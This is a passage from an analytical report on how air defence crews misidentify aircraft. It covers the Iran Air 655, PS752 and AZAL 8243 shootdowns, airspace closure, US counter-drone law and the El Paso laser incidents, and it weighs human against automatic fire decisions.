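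The time left to intervene should be measured from when the wrong label appears to the last moment an order to stop would still work. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to open and read the track data, 25 seconds to ask another unit about it, and five seconds to stop the engagement. A minute is enough for all three steps, but ten seconds is too short even to read the data and stop the shot. Whether better supervision could have saved the Tornado therefore depends heavily on the disputed timing of that case. Drills should also measure how long an order to stop takes to reach the person who can carry it out. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, an order that took five minutes to arrive would have been too late to stop the second missile.

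Commanders can agree in advance what to do when a crew or system falls short. For example, a battery could leave automatic mode if its IFF equipment fails a test or if its operators regularly run out of time in drills. It would then need other protection against ballistic missiles, such as cover from a neighbouring battery, because semi-automatic mode might leave too little time to stop them.

The last check is to compare the system's labels with outside data. Agreement between several stations is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If three stations each independently mislabel one friendly track in 100, all three will be wrong about only one friendly track in a million. If they share interference or a data link, all three could be wrong about almost one in 100. The two batteries and the command centre in the F/A-18 case were probably closer to having shared errors than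 independent ones.

A radar aircraft with its own sensors and the carrier's list of aircraft that haven't landed yet are better comparisons. On Gettysburg, that list should have corrected the belief that all friendly aircraft were back. After the Tornado loss, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that a control authority test the IFF of every aircraft after take-off. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during its mission, so this test might well have revealed the fault hours before the jet came within range of the battery.

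## Preventing the shooting down of airliners

An airliner can't answer an air defence battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and its pilots usually don't know that the battery is tracking them. At least three times since 1988, an air defence crew expecting an attack has mistakenly fired at an airliner. These incidents killed 504 people in total.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. It left at 9:47 by the ship's clocks, 27 minutes late, according to a US Navy history quoted in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*. About seven minutes later, on the captain's order, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

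The cruiser's Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily on a constant heading and sending a civil transponder code throughout, according to the data tapes described in Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. But people in the ship's combat information centre reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, and then said the aircraft was descending.

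Both reports may have accurately described other aircraft. An operator may have left the IFF query pointing at Bandar Abbas and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The system also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and some later analysts think it gave the old number to an American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the American aircraft's data. If so, the sensors worked, but the design of the display contributed to the mistake.

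The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led to little punishment. The defence secretary approved its findings but wanted an administrative censure withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, investigators found that the crew had been under severe stress, and they faulted one officer for not adequately verifying information he gave the captain. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. The captain was in effect waiting for proof that the aircraft was harmless, but its pilots did not know they were under suspicion and so had no reason to offer it.

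Critics doubt that stress alone explains the shootdown. John Barry and Roger Charles argued in Newsweek in 1992 that the cruiser Vincennes was inside Iranian waters at the time and that the Navy had concealed this, a charge that bears mainly on who was to blame. The crew of the frigate Sides, which was also tracking the aircraft, judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. That judgement is more relevant to prevention, because it suggests that a crew could read the data correctly in time, at least if it was not also fighting gunboats.

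### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American base in Iraq and prepared for retaliation. It kept its airspace open, but the military told controllers that every airline departure now needed military clearance, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). Two hours later, at 6:10, the military cleared a Ukrainian Boeing 737 to leave Tehran, World of Aviation reports. The aircraft took off at about 6:12, its transponder stopped transmitting at about 6:15, and it crashed at about 6:18, killing all 176 people aboard.

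The missiles came from a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radar. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* reports that the crew had moved the vehicle about 100 metres without realigning it, which left its direction readings wrong by 105 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west on a heading of 309 degrees, but the operator's display showed a heading of 56 degrees, as if it were arriving from the south-west. An error of that size makes an aircraft 10 km away appear nearly 16 km from its true position.

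The operator could not get an answer from the coordination centre and fired, although Iranian procedure required him to hold fire without an order. The first missile probably hit. The operator kept tracking the aircraft and fired a second, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain Of Mistakes In Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). The Iranian investigators describe a chain of errors, each of which was necessary for the shootdown, in Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*.

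Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, disputes how much of the blame falls on one operator. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian government forensic team thinks the crew probably failed to correct the launcher's alignment in the six hours after it was deployed, and that commanders should have noticed. The crew had to contact command to tell airliners from hostile targets, so they had very likely discussed earlier departures with command that morning. Each discussion was a chance to notice that an airliner appeared in the wrong part of the sky.

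The Forensic Team also argues that the misalignment alone should not have led to a launch. This is convincing, because rotating the picture by 105 degrees changes an aircraft's apparent direction but not its height, speed or rate of climb. There is no reason for a cruise missile to keep climbing when it is close to its target, and the team thinks a working Tor should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. But the team could not examine the launcher or question its crew, so it can't establish what the operator saw.

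### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 flew from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone raid. *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, from Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport, transcribes the flight recorders, which document the airliner's movements well. The evidence about the air defence crew comes from leaks. The Insider's *Russian officer’s report on December passenger plane strike published by Azerbaijani media* reproduces a statement by the captain of a Pantsir near the city. After speaking to him, the journalists consider the statement most likely authentic. Caucasian Knot's *Azerbaijani journalists publish names of those involved in AZAL plane crash* summarises a chronology from Minval, an Azerbaijani outlet that did not name its sources.

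| Moscow time | Airliner | Air defence |
|---|---|---|
| 3:26 | | A drone alert begins in the region |
| 6:56 | Takes off from Baku | |
| 7:26 | Crew reports losing both GPS receivers | |
| 8:02–8:07 | Grozny tower loses it on radar but keeps radio contact | |
| 8:09 | Approaching Grozny to land | Radars of the local air defence division lose steady track of it |
| 8:11 | | The Pantsir's radar detects a possible target |
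| 8:11:42 | Crew tells the tower it is returning to Baku | |
| 8:12 | | Division commander orders the airspace closed within 50 km of Grozny airport |
| 8:13 | | Command post orders the captain by phone to destroy the target |
| 8:13:31 | First bang | |
| 8:13:54 | The last of three hydraulic systems loses pressure | |
| 8:13:56 | Second bang | |
| 9:28 | Crashes near Aktau, Kazakhstan; 38 of the 67 people aboard die | |

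The captain puts the first launch at 8:13:33, two seconds after the first bang, so his clock and the recorder's must differ by at least several seconds. He writes that the Pantsir reported a miss before he ordered the second shot. All three hydraulic systems had lost pressure by the second bang, so the first missile probably did the decisive damage. The pilots at first suspected a bird strike. They flew on for more than an hour, steering with engine thrust because the control surfaces no longer responded.

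The captain appears to have been tracking the airliner itself. He gives the target's speed as 118 metres a second, close to the 225 knots (116 metres a second) on the flight recorder. That is more than twice the speed of a propeller drone, but a jet drone can fly that fast at 1,300 metres, the height he gives for the target. The Insider concludes that the military had every indication of a crewed aircraft, partly because no drone flies so fast at an altitude of 8 km. In the captain's statement, however, 8 km is the distance to the target.

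The climb is better evidence, because the target rose from 490 to 1,300 metres in about a minute, and an attack drone near the end of its flight would normally descend. The course fits less well. The captain's last two positions imply a course roughly west, while the airliner was turning from north-west towards north. In voice messages that Minval obtained, the captain claims to have fired in a completely different direction and suggests that fragments may have hit the aircraft.

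Russia at first resisted accepting responsibility. When Kazakhstan's preliminary report described holes in the tail, left wing and left engine, Russia's aviation agency replied that the report reached no conclusion about the cause, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russia had fired two missiles, which he said had exploded about 10 metres from the aircraft. Putin blamed the presence of a Ukrainian drone and a "technical malfunction" of the air defence system, in remarks published by the President of Azerbaijan (2025).

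The two governments announced a compensation settlement in April 2026. Azerbaijan's *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system". If the captain's statement is genuine, this wording is misleading, because he received an order to fire and gave two himself. In that case, the shots were deliberate but the target was misidentified. Azerbaijan has dropped its demand that Russia punish those responsible, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. Russia's foreign minister said in July that the countries had settled every issue connected with the crash (Mironov, 2026, *РФ и Азербайджан урегулировали все вопросы, связанные с авиакатастрофой AZAL*).

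Kazakhstan's investigation is apparently still open. According to its interim statement of December 2025, reported in Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau*, warhead fragments presumably caused the damage, but the statement does not identify the weapon they came from. Putin had said two months earlier that the damage came mainly from missile debris, not warhead fragments. The final report may settle that point. It is less likely to explain why a command post ordered fire at an unidentified target, because such investigations don't assign blame and Russia controls most of the military evidence.

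### Whether automatic fire would have been safer

People decided to fire in all three cases, so human approval by itself did not protect the airliners.

| | Iran Air 655 | Flight 752 | Flight 8243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climbing after take-off | Climbing after take-off | Climbing after an abandoned landing |
| What the sensors held | Correct heading, climb and civil code | Wrong direction; the rest is not public | Speed and climb that fit an airliner; no view through fog |
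| What the crew believed | An F-14 was attacking | A hostile target was approaching | Probably a drone |
| Who decided | The ship's captain | The launcher's operator, without permission | A command post, by phone |
| Time before firing | About 7 minutes from take-off | Under 3 minutes from take-off | About 2½ minutes from detection |
| Dead | 290 | 176 | 38 |

Each aircraft was close to an airport. An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres is hard to confuse with a drone or a cruise missile, but one that has just taken off or is about to land flies lower and slower, and is often turning. The danger of such a mistake is therefore greatest around an open airport within range of a battery, and the battery is likely to defend that airport.

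Automation could have prevented some of the errors. Software that reads height from its own record would not have treated Flight 655 as descending, as long as it matched the data to the right track. A launcher that physically can't fire without a code from headquarters would have stopped the Tor operator, but such a lock works equally well when a human selects the targets and decides when to fire.

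Other errors would have remained. Software would have received the same wrong direction from the misaligned Tor as the operator did. Whether software would have fired on Flight 8243 would have depended on its criteria for engaging a target. A rule to engage anything that flies below 1,000 metres and slower than 150 metres a second and gives no friendly reply would catch many drones, but it would also have covered this airliner. Flight 655 was far too high to meet the conditions in the earlier example of a ship with one automatic sector, but a looser rule covering anything that approached without a friendly reply would have included it.

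Automatic fire would also have added risks. The captain near Grozny had about two and a half minutes in which someone could have asked the control tower what was flying there, though apparently nobody did. A Pantsir in automatic mode would probably have fired within seconds, leaving no time to ask. Software that assigns tracks a higher probability of being hostile during a raid, as in the earlier Bayesian example, could also have reproduced the crews' expectation of attack.

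In the Tor case, if the launcher was misaligned for most of its six hours in position, the crew may have let earlier airliners pass even though their directions looked wrong. An automatic system that used direction as a criterion could have fired at the first one. A person who makes a mistake once may decide correctly at other times, whereas software with the same inputs and settings will usually repeat the error.

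### Closing the airspace

Closing the airspace is the most reliable protection, because it doesn't require an air-defence crew to identify an airliner under pressure. But a closure has to cover every height the weapons can reach. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) was flying at 33,000 feet over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 when a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed it, killing all 298 people aboard. Ukraine had closed the airspace there only up to 32,000 feet. The Buk crew also misidentified its target, but it was apparently hunting Ukrainian military aircraft, not defending against an expected attack.

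The drone alert around Grozny began three and a half hours before Flight 8243 left Baku, so closing the airspace then would have kept the aircraft on the ground. According to Minval's chronology, the closure order came about a minute and a half before the first shot. At 118 metres a second, an aircraft at the centre of a closed area with a 50 km radius needs about seven minutes to leave. A battery should therefore treat the airspace as occupied until controllers confirm that the last aircraft has landed or left.

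States at war have reasons to keep their airspace open. Closure costs airlines and airports money, strands travellers and cuts off areas that depend on air transport. A government may also fear that closure will look like an admission that it can't protect its airspace, or will warn an enemy of a planned strike. Where drones arrive almost every night, closing for each alert can keep airspace shut almost all the time. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when the full-scale invasion began in 2022, but Russia has relied heavily on temporary restrictions around particular airports.

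Airliners may offer some protection to a state that leaves its airspace open. In May 2025, Indian officers accused Pakistan of leaving its airspace open during a drone attack and using airliners as a shield, and said that Indian air defences had shown restraint. Whether or not the accusation was fair, a defender who sees airliners among attacking drones has to hold fire or risk shooting down an airliner.

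The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, gives the main responsibility to the state that controls the airspace. In Doc 10084, its guidance on conflict zones, ICAO asks that state to assess the threat, warn airlines, and restrict or close routes where necessary. Airlines should also make their own assessment and not assume that open airspace is safe. In Doc 9554, ICAO asks armed forces and air traffic controllers to coordinate in advance and keep reliable communications. ICAO can't close a country's airspace itself, so the system depends on a government at war to assess the danger in its own airspace honestly. Kazakhstan's commission has set up a working group to study how the risk assessment for Flight 8243 compares with Doc 10084.

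### Checks before a battery fires

If the airspace stays open, battery crews need to know which airliners are in it. Iran's civil-military coordination centre had radar and flight data for Flight 752, but Iran has never shown whether anyone passed the data to the missile unit, according to *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report. In Grozny, tower controllers were talking to Flight 8243 throughout. They had cleared the aircraft to land and then heard that the crew was turning back. A call to the tower between 8:11 and 8:13 would probably have identified the target.

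A feed of transponder positions is not enough by itself. Flight 8243 had lost its GPS, probably because of jamming meant to stop drones, and according to The Insider it had also stopped broadcasting its position reliably. The tower's radar lost it for about five minutes. Controllers still knew roughly where it was from the radio, so a military liaison officer in the tower could have passed on its approximate position.

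Software could also keep an airliner on the display after radar contact is lost. The division reportedly lost its steady track at 8:09, and the Pantsir detected an unknown target at 8:11. At 118 metres a second, the airliner could have travelled about 14 km in those two minutes. Any new track within that distance of the last known position may be the missing airliner, and the system should warn the air-defence crew before anyone can approve a shot.

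Air corridors make identification easier, but only if the rules for firing take them into account. The United States later acknowledged that Flight 655 had been inside a commercial corridor, at 12,000 feet and not descending. The ship's crew still wanted proof that it was harmless, so being in the corridor did not protect it. A stricter rule would forbid fire inside a corridor unless other evidence showed that the object was hostile. Around airports, the protected area also has to include the paths aircraft take after an abandoned landing. Flight 8243 made two failed attempts to land and followed headings from the tower, so a narrow corridor lined up with the runway would have missed much of its route.

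Alignment is easier to check. After every move, the crew can point the radar at a mast whose direction it knows, or compare the radar's bearing for a departing airliner with the control tower's. One comparison would expose an error of 105 degrees, though an error of a degree or two would be harder to notice. The launcher could also lock whenever it moves, until someone enters a successful check. That would have protected Flight 752 even if the crew had forgotten the procedure.

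A second source of evidence helps if it can fail independently of the first. The captain of the Vincennes could have asked the Sides for its assessment. Near Grozny, the Pantsir's camera should have been the second source, but the Pantsir's captain told the command post that fog had prevented visual confirmation, and the order to fire stood. A check that can't be completed should trigger another, such as the call to the tower.

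Waiting for that check can let a real drone through. At 118 metres a second, a target flying straight at the launcher from 7 km away arrives in 59 seconds. But the captain's target was moving away from him. It was 7,000 metres away at his last report, 7,300 at the first launch and 8,000 at the second. It might still have threatened something else in the city, but the Pantsir was in no immediate danger, and he could have followed the target for longer before firing.

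The last safeguard is to hold fire when contact with command is lost. Iran already had this rule, but the Tor operator broke it, which is a good argument for enforcing it with a physical lock. However, an enemy could then stop a battery from firing by jamming its radio, unless commanders use the fallback described earlier and still let the battery engage objects on a ballistic path.

Contact with command is not much of a safeguard if command knows no more than the crew. The captain near Grozny had an unstable mobile connection, while a fibre-optic cable lay unconnected at his position. He received permission to fire by phone, but apparently no information about the airliner. An order to fire on a track near an open airport should therefore include confirmation that someone has checked with air traffic control within the last minute, and the crew should have the right to refuse an order without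 it.

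## Engaging drones over home territory in peacetime

Unlike a wartime battery crew, police guarding an airport or a stadium in peacetime find that nearly every drone they detect is harmless. The pilot is usually a hobbyist, a photographer or another public agency. As in the earlier example of one hostile track among 10,000, even accurate software will raise many more false alarms than real ones. But some threats are real. In November 2026, the US attorney general cited the arrest of five men who had allegedly planned to fly armed drones around a White House event, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

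Every method of stopping a drone can harm bystanders. If a drone flying at 15 metres a second loses all power at a height of 100 metres, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands nearly 70 metres further on. People in a war may accept that risk because the drone would otherwise explode, but in peacetime a camera drone will probably fly home if police leave it alone. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) notes that jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners. Jamming can also cut off nearby mobile phones, even for emergency calls. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going and may dazzle a pilot far beyond it.

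American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one may break laws that protect airliners, such as the Aircraft Sabotage Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape*. Intercepting a drone's control signals may also break wiretapping law. Stadium security guards could therefore commit a federal crime by bringing down a drone, even if it looked dangerous. Government agencies need a statute that exempts them from these laws.

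### Who may act in the United States

| Who | What they may protect | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Designated sites and assets, such as nuclear forces, missile defences and closed bases, and the people there | Coordinate with the aviation regulator; warn the drone's operator first when practicable |
| Homeland Security and Justice departments | Designated sites and, since December 2025, the public more generally | The action must be necessary to enforce the law, protect the public or counter a credible threat |
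| Energy Department | Certain nuclear sites | Develop its methods with the Transportation Department |
| State and local police, prison staff | People, large venues, infrastructure and prisons | FBI training, approved equipment, notice to federal agencies |

*Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, a section of the U.S. Code, gives the military powers ranging from tracking a drone to destroying it with "reasonable force". These powers expire at the end of 2030. The Pentagon must coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, before any action that might affect air safety. If the transportation secretary objects, the defence secretary has to consult, but the law doesn't require the FAA's consent. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, made the same point at a Senate hearing in February 2026. The Energy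 Department has similar powers at its nuclear sites, according to PolicyRisk.

Congress first gave counter-drone powers to the Justice and Homeland Security departments in 2018. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 broadened those powers and extended similar ones to state and local police. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned* (2026) describes two certificates under the federal rule of July 2026. One requires an online course and qualifies officers to detect drones and warn their operators. The other qualifies them to disable or destroy drones and requires a two-week course at the FBI's training centre in Alabama.

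Under the interim rule described in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule on State and Local Counter-Drone* (2026), a police force must give 30 days' notice before an operation that may involve disabling drones, and submit a signed plan at least seven days ahead. It must tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on the equipment, or as soon as practicable, and report any action within 48 hours. Knowingly skipping the required notices can carry a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation.

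This timetable suits a scheduled football match better than a drone that appears over a town without warning. Prisons and other permanent sites can get a standing plan for up to a year. Training is a tighter limit. By 1 July 2026, the FBI centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies. Lawfare points out that local police are usually the first to encounter a drone threat, so most of the officers who respond first will not be authorised to disable the drone.

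Jamming also requires permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio use. In July the FCC gave qualifying police forces permission for 180 days, which ends in late December unless the FCC renews it. CTIA, the wireless industry's association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA wants police to coordinate with affected networks before deploying a jammer, and it wants a monitored trial before wider use. It also argues that Congress never exempted local police from the ban on deliberate interference. The legal argument may fail, but a trial would produce evidence on how far the interference spreads.

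### The laser at El Paso

In February 2026, the FAA and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a counter-drone laser was safe to use near El Paso, Texas. The Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a military laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside the city's airport. CBP fired it at what it thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. A US official told NPR that the target appears to have been a metallic party balloon (Michigan Public, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). A later report in Fortune (2026) says the laser hit nothing, which may mean only that it hit no drone. Officials gave the balloon account to several news organisations, so it is probably right.

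CBP fired the laser without notifying the FAA, according to another Fortune (2026) report. But the FAA already knew about the laser, and one of its lawyers had warned Pentagon and border officials for several days that the agency would close the airspace if uncoordinated tests continued. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, DW reports. After the balloon incident on 9 February, the Pentagon told the FAA that the tests would continue.

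Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace within ten nautical miles of El Paso, up to nearly 18,000 feet. It said the closure would last ten days but lifted it less than eight hours later. By then, airlines had cancelled 14 flights and medical evacuation flights had diverted to Las Cruces, 45 miles away. The FAA had not told the city or its representative in Congress, Veronica Escobar. The Trump administration blamed a cartel drone incursion, but Escobar said this was not what Congress had heard.

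About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, 50 miles to the south-east, used a laser to shoot down a drone that seemed threatening. The drone belonged to CBP, which had reportedly not told the soldiers it was flying there. The FAA closed more airspace, this time until June. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate both incidents jointly (Reuters, 2026). In June, a congressman from New Mexico was still seeking a report from the Pentagon on its coordination with other agencies (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

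The FAA and the military tested the laser together in March. On 10 April, the FAA (2026) announced that the system did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft" with proper controls. According to DroneLife, the review covered effects on aircraft, their electronics and pilots' vision, and the resulting agreement lets the military use the laser under set conditions without immediately closing the airspace. This should prevent another closure like the one at El Paso, but it doesn't address the mistakes that led to the shots, because a laser that is safe for airliners can still hit a balloon or another agency's drone. A shared list of government drones in flight would have been more useful at Fort Hancock.

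The laser first shot down drones in regular operations on 25 and 26 August. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it destroyed 11 over ten days and that, according to the military, suspected drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley fell by about 75 per cent. Officials acknowledged that drone operators may have moved to other routes. Ten days is also too short to show a lasting effect.

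### The November agreement and the memo

On 9 November 2026, the departments of Transportation, Defense (called the Department of War by the administration), Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement to extend this kind of review to other counter-drone systems. The FAA will "quickly review" proposed systems, assess their risks, share any data on unsafe conditions and recommend remedies. The departments will also cooperate on technical requirements and field tests, according to IANS's *USA expand counter-drone cooperation* (2026).

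If the FAA thinks a system needs further safeguards, it can impose its own, including airspace restrictions. It already had that power in February and used it at El Paso. The main improvement is that the FAA should now see a system before anyone fires it. The departments haven't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the FAA can block a system or who has the final say when the FAA and the Pentagon disagree.

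A memo from defence secretary Pete Hegseth, dated four days earlier, presses officials to quickly approve requests to use counter-drone equipment. They must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo updates a 28 September directive that told reviewers to treat delays as operational risks and ordered a search for ways to speed up radio-frequency decisions.

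The agreement gives officials a reason to wait for a safety review, but under the memo, waiting counts against them. If the memo had applied in February, an official who withheld the laser from 9 February until the meeting planned for the 20th would have had to record 11 days of "risk of inaction". The official who let CBP fire at the balloon would have had no delay to record, even though the shot led to the closure of a city's airport.

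A good argument for the memo is that a delay can leave a base undefended without anyone being held accountable, and a written record lets commanders see which reviews take too long. The task force will also collect hazard assessments and approved safety measures, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Reviewers could then reuse earlier tests, saving time without lowering the standard.

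The memo is aimed at "self-imposed restrictions", which arguably don't include a duty to coordinate that Congress wrote into law. The Pentagon could make this explicit by not counting FAA review time as a delay, perhaps with a deadline for the FAA to answer. It could also require officials to record the risks of acting, such as a missing safety assessment or an unconfirmed target. Otherwise, an official who is unsure will find it easier to approve a request than to question it.

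### Poland and Germany

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones, many of them unarmed decoys, entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four of them, and several airports closed, including Warsaw's main one. The worst damage to a home was in the village of Wyryki, where the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had malfunctioned and hit a house. Nobody was hurt. Prime minister Donald Tusk reasonably said that Russia bore the responsibility, but a missile that misses a drone over home territory can still do more damage than the drone.

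Most drone incursions in Germany involve drones of unknown origin over airports and military sites. One night in October 2025, drone sightings stopped flights at Munich airport and disrupted travel for nearly 3,000 passengers. German law gives the police the main responsibility for such cases. The armed forces could help by forcing an aircraft away or firing warning shots, but could not shoot it down. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let them shoot down a hijacked airliner, because doing so would sacrifice the innocent people aboard.

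That objection doesn't apply to drones, because they have nobody aboard. A reform that the German cabinet adopted in November 2025 lets the armed forces fire at a drone when a state asks for help, as a last resort against a threat to people's lives or a critical installation. This permission is narrower than the one Poland needed that September, when drones were coming from a war in a neighbouring country and pilots had good reason to think they were hostile. The German test would be hard to apply at Munich airport, because lights in the night sky give little evidence of what a drone is carrying or where its pilot means to send it. The airport can stop flights on that evidence, but the armed forces could hardly use it to justify opening fire.

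### The decision at an airport or stadium

| Step | How it works | Main risk to others | What software may do under the US police rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar, cameras and radio receivers follow the drone | Loss of privacy | Run continuously |
| Find the pilot | Receivers read the drone's identification broadcast or locate the controller | Police may confront the wrong person | Estimate the position |
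| Warn | Police contact the pilot by radio, loudspeaker or in person | A public warning may alarm a crowd | Apparently send a warning by itself |
| Take over the radio link | Equipment sends the drone commands to land | The drone may land badly or fly off | Prepare the attempt; an officer must judge the threat first |
| Jam | A transmitter drowns out the control link or GPS | Phones, networks and aircraft may lose signals | The same |
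| Destroy | A laser, net, projectile or interceptor brings the drone down | Debris, stray shots or a stray beam | The same |

Defenders usually try to take over a drone's control link before jamming it, because a takeover affects only that drone, while a jammer affects every receiver on the same frequency within range. Neither method works on a drone that flies a preset route without a control link. Jamming GPS may send such a drone off course, but not necessarily away from the crowd.

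Suppose a stadium's sensors detect a drone 3 km away, approaching at 15 metres a second. It will arrive in 200 seconds. If the crew needs 30 seconds to confirm the track and locate the pilot, and a police patrol needs another two minutes to reach the pilot, the drone will be 750 metres away when the patrol arrives. Trying to take over the drone's control link might take another 30 seconds. The drone would then be 300 metres away, leaving 20 seconds to jam or destroy it.

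The crew therefore has to send the patrol, warn the pilot and prepare to take over the link at the same time. It also has to agree beforehand how close the drone may come before it takes each stronger measure, and should choose where debris can land. A drone that loses power 100 metres from the stands may fall short of them, but just before kick-off it could land on people queuing outside.

Vincent reports that Devin Kowalski of the FBI told reporters that even a harmless payload dropped at a large event could set off a stampede. Firing a weapon overhead could do the same, so when a camera drone hovers above a crowd, it may be safer to leave it alone while police find the pilot.

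At an airport, unlike at a full stadium, controllers can remove the most vulnerable targets by stopping departures and telling arriving aircraft to break off their approach, which also gives police more time. Jamming is particularly dangerous near an airport because aircraft use radio signals to land. An airliner on its final approach flies at about 70 metres a second and covers 21 km in five minutes, so under the police rule, controllers might not hear about a jammer until that aircraft had landed. Coordinating with the FAA before the operation is therefore a better safeguard than the five-minute notice, though police should also call the tower before they switch anything on.

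### Automatic action and false alarms

Under the police rule, officers must consider all the circumstances and find a credible threat before they disrupt or destroy a drone. This appears to rule out automatic mode, even if officers decide before a match that any drone inside a certain line is a threat. The circumstances include the drone's behaviour and the pilot's response to a warning, which nobody can know in advance.

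The military's statute does not require approval of each shot or mention automatic action, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also applies. In Ryan's account of the border laser, the system tracks the target and directs the beam, while troops use it on aircraft they consider a threat. There is little reason to automate more than this against a single drone at a civil site. The stadium crew had 200 seconds and spent most of that time finding the pilot and trying to take over the drone's control link. A faster decision to fire would not shorten those steps.

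FBI director Kash Patel said that over 700 drones were seized during the 2026 World Cup, an average of about nine for each of the 78 matches in the United States. This is the best-known figure from the tournament, but it doesn't measure false alarms. A seizure proves that there was a drone, but the pilot may only have been a fan who ignored a flight ban. The figure also leaves out every alert that turned out to be a bird, an aircraft or a permitted drone. Calculating a false alarm rate would require the FBI to publish how many alerts its teams received, how many involved a drone, and how many of those drones posed a threat.

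The evidence of misidentification is clearer for the public than for trained crews. In late 2024, thousands of people reported mysterious drones over New Jersey and nearby states. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 led to further investigation. Investigators attributed most of the sightings to permitted drones and misidentified objects such as ordinary aircraft. Trained crews with radar should do better than people looking up at night, but they make the same kind of mistake, as they did with the balloon and the CBP drone.

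The border laser's record is too short to show how often it is fired at harmless targets. Both February targets that became public were harmless. The military describes the 11 drones it destroyed in August and September as suspicious, and CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) reports regular coordination with the FAA since the El Paso closure. But even if all 11 belonged to cartels, the share of mistaken shots could be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

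Better figures may come from the reports that Congress now requires. The Pentagon has to publish how many drones it detected and acted against, and whether it seized, damaged or destroyed each one "properly or improperly". Police forces must report the unintended consequences of their actions to the FBI. As the U.S. Code and the Congressional Research Service describe them, neither requirement clearly covers a false alarm that a crew recognised in time. Those cases would best show how often the sensors are wrong and how often people catch the error.

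## Anticipating how attackers adapt

A defence's track record only shows how well it worked against the drones it has already faced. Russia has changed its drones repeatedly since it began launching Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, so anyone buying a defensive system or writing rules for one has to guess what it will face in a few years. One common guess is that jamming will push attackers towards drones that guide themselves, and that these drones will then force defenders to automate firing. The evidence from Ukraine is stronger for the shift to self-guided drones than for the need to automate firing.

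### Moves and countermoves since 2022

The first Shaheds flew to preset coordinates at about 185 km/h (Mukhina, *Russia’s first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, 2026). They relied partly on satellite navigation, so Ukraine learned to jam or falsify the signals. This gave Ukraine a cheap layer of defence that worked on many drones at once. On 26 November 2024, Ukraine's Air Force counted 188 drones, shot down 76 and lost track of 95, many of them probably because of jamming.

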